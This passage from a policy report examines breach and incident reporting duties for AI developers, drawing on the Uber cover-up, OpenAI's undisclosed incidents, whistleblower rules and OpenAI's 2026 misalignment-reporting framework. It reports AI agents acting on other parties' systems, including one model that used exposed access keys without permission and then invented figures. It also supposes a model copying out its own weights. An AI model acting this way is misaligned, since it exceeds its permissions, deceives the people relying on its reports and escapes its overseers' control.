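Audits in Laube and Böhme's model also can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the fine. They concluded that it is hard to set fines that benefit society overall. New York and Illinois avoid punishing honest ignorance because the duty to report depends on what the developer has learned, but this rewards a developer for watching its systems less carefully.

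In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) predicted that reporting duties would lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. That would be especially bad for model weights, since the developer can't get a stolen copy back after detecting the theft.

In the model, mandatory reporting works best when breaches spread easily between companies, reporting places little burden on them, and the authority is good at warning others. Breaches probably do spread easily between AI developers, because they share cloud hosts and software suppliers. It is unknown whether Cal OES or New York's new office can turn a theft report into useful warnings.

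### Concealment on record

The ride-hailing company Uber hid a breach in 2016. That November, two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 American driver's license numbers. Ten days earlier, its security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards people for reporting security flaws. It also had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

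Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed the breach in November 2017, after about a year of secrecy, and fired Sullivan. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A federal jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means actively concealing someone else's crime. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

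A change of management exposed the Uber breach, and the same could happen at any AI developer. The person who runs a cover-up can also face a criminal penalty himself, as Sullivan did, whereas a fine falls on the company. But Sullivan's conviction depended on the active steps he took to hide the crime while the FTC was already investigating Uber, so a developer that simply didn't report a theft would not come close to repeating his conduct. It would come close if it paid a thief for stolen weights and recorded the payment as a bug bounty, particularly if it had just answered a regulator's questions about security.

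According to the New York Times, OpenAI's executives decided not to publicly announce the early 2023 intrusion into its staff forum because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The first reason roughly matches what breach notification laws cover. The second was the company's own judgment, which nobody with access to intelligence could check because OpenAI didn't tell the FBI.

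An employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, afterwards sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He has said the memo was a factor. The company denies this and says he leaked information.

In 2026, outsiders were the first to reveal several incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted on other people's systems, including those at Hugging Face, DseWiki and RubyGems. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident and chosen not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. Euractiv noted that the Commission had warned AI developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously.

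Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents of this kind months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

These cases could make the discovery of a weight theft look more likely than it is. The agents left thousands of edits on a public wiki, where anyone could find them, whereas the evidence of a theft is mostly in the developer's own logs.

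### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have real security reasons to limit what they disclose. An early announcement can tip off a thief who is still inside the network or point other attackers to a flaw the company hasn't fixed. If the stolen weights belong to a leading model, potential buyers may also learn from the news that criminals have a copy to sell.

California's legislature accepted part of this argument. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature justifies keeping reports from the public by saying that disclosing them could "compromise the response to an incident."

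The argument that a company needs time to fix the weakness is strongest for short delays. In 2011 Sony took several days to announce a breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts and said it had needed the time to fix the weakness. Amir and colleagues accept such delays as legitimate but consider the explanation less plausible as weeks pass. Law enforcement can also ask a company to stay quiet during an investigation, but Amir and colleagues found no such request in any of their 47 withheld cases.

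Security is also a much better reason to withhold details from the public than to withhold a report from the government. A confidential notice that omits the unfixed flaw would help other attackers very little, though government systems do get hacked. OpenAI's reported reasons in 2023, and those it gave for the wiki in 2026, were reasons for thinking that the events were not serious enough to disclose, and had little to do with protecting its defenses.

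### Employees who know about a breach

The more people know about a hidden theft, the more likely a whistleblower is to reveal it. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 50 employees it is 92%. The real chance per employee is probably much lower than 5%. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion at a company meeting, and the story took 15 months to reach the press.

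SB 53 tries to make it safer for employees to speak to the government. Developers may not retaliate against any employee who reports a violation of the act, such as a missing incident report. Covered employees, who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. The act also bars contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports.

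Large developers must run a channel for anonymous internal disclosures, send monthly updates to the person who made each disclosure, and pass the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. This can affect a developer's decision about whether to report a breach, because once directors have read that weights are missing, the company can hardly claim later that it didn't know.

These protections may not cover someone who reports a theft that has injured nobody. The developer's silence about the theft is not a violation, so a security engineer who wants to report it must rely on the protection for reporting dangers. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, which helps an engineer who thinks the weights are badly protected. But the engineer must reasonably believe that the danger reaches the definition's threshold for mass harm, and must be a covered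 employee. The Institute for Law & AI considers it an open question whether that term covers everyone who works on information security or only a safety team. On the narrow reading, the people most likely to discover a theft of weights would have no protection for reporting it.

The other gaps are clearer:

- Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them for security testing. Lawmakers removed them from the bill in September 2025.
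- The act doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press, even when danger is imminent.
- The Attorney General's channel has no confidentiality requirement, and nothing expressly bars a company from trying to identify an anonymous internal reporter.
- The Labor Commissioner can fine a company that retaliates up to $10,000, which is nothing to a company with $500 million in revenue. The employee's own lawsuit is the real deterrent.

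Illinois has adopted nearly the same rules for covered employees. New York's AI law has no such rules, but the Institute notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety, so a contractor in New York may be better protected than one in California. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also extends to contractors and to relatives who might face retaliation for a report. It protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

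### Auditors, rivals and legal protection

Illinois will be the first state to require something like the audits in Laube and Böhme's model. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted report to the state.

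The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, which must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The act does not direct the auditor to search for unreported thefts, but an auditor who tests those controls properly would ask for the incident log. If the developer lied in reply, the auditor would become a witness to the lie. New York's financial regulator found the unreported breach at Residential Mortgage Services this way, during an examination.

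OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company can support such a rule out of self-interest. If it alone discloses breaches, customers may conclude that it is less secure than rivals that stay quiet, and a law that requires those rivals to disclose too removes that disadvantage.

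Economists are less optimistic that developers will warn each other voluntarily. In the studies that Laube and Böhme review, companies share security information when their assets complement each other and withhold it when the assets are substitutes. Leading AI models are close substitutes. Other economic models they review predict more sharing when an attack on one company endangers the others, as it does when developers rent servers from the same host. The agreement among Frontier Model Forum members may therefore work best for sharing warnings about threats to shared suppliers and worst for getting members to admit that their own weights were stolen.

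Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of reporting. Suppose the states in the worked example adopted CIRCIA's rule that nobody can use a report as evidence in court, and this cut the developer's expected cost from $20 million to $5 million. With first-violation fines in all three states, the break-even chance of discovery would fall from 87% to 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%. Raising the combined fines from $3 million to $12 million would have the same effect, since the break-even chance depends only on the ratio of the expected cost to the fines. Legal protection might be easier to pass, because the companies would support it.

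### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026, five days after the RubyGems revelations, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on its models' behavior. Misalignment means that a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. In one case, a model found exposed access keys, used them without permission to look for earnings figures, and invented the figures when the search failed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". One of the six cases dated from October 2025 and became public about 11 months later.

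Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then sort into one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, have no timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the track for complex cases.

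The framework changes incentives inside the company. When an employee flags a case, the record makes a later decision not to publish harder to explain. Journalists can also compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise. But the deadlines constrain OpenAI less when a case is more embarrassing, because its own staff decide what to publish, nobody outside can penalize the company for leaving something out, and it can withdraw the policy at any time.

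The framework covers what models do, so it would apply to a model that copied out its own weights, probably on the track without a deadline, but not to a person who stole them. OpenAI has said that it is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. The security reports could cover stolen weights, but OpenAI had not published the details when it announced the framework.
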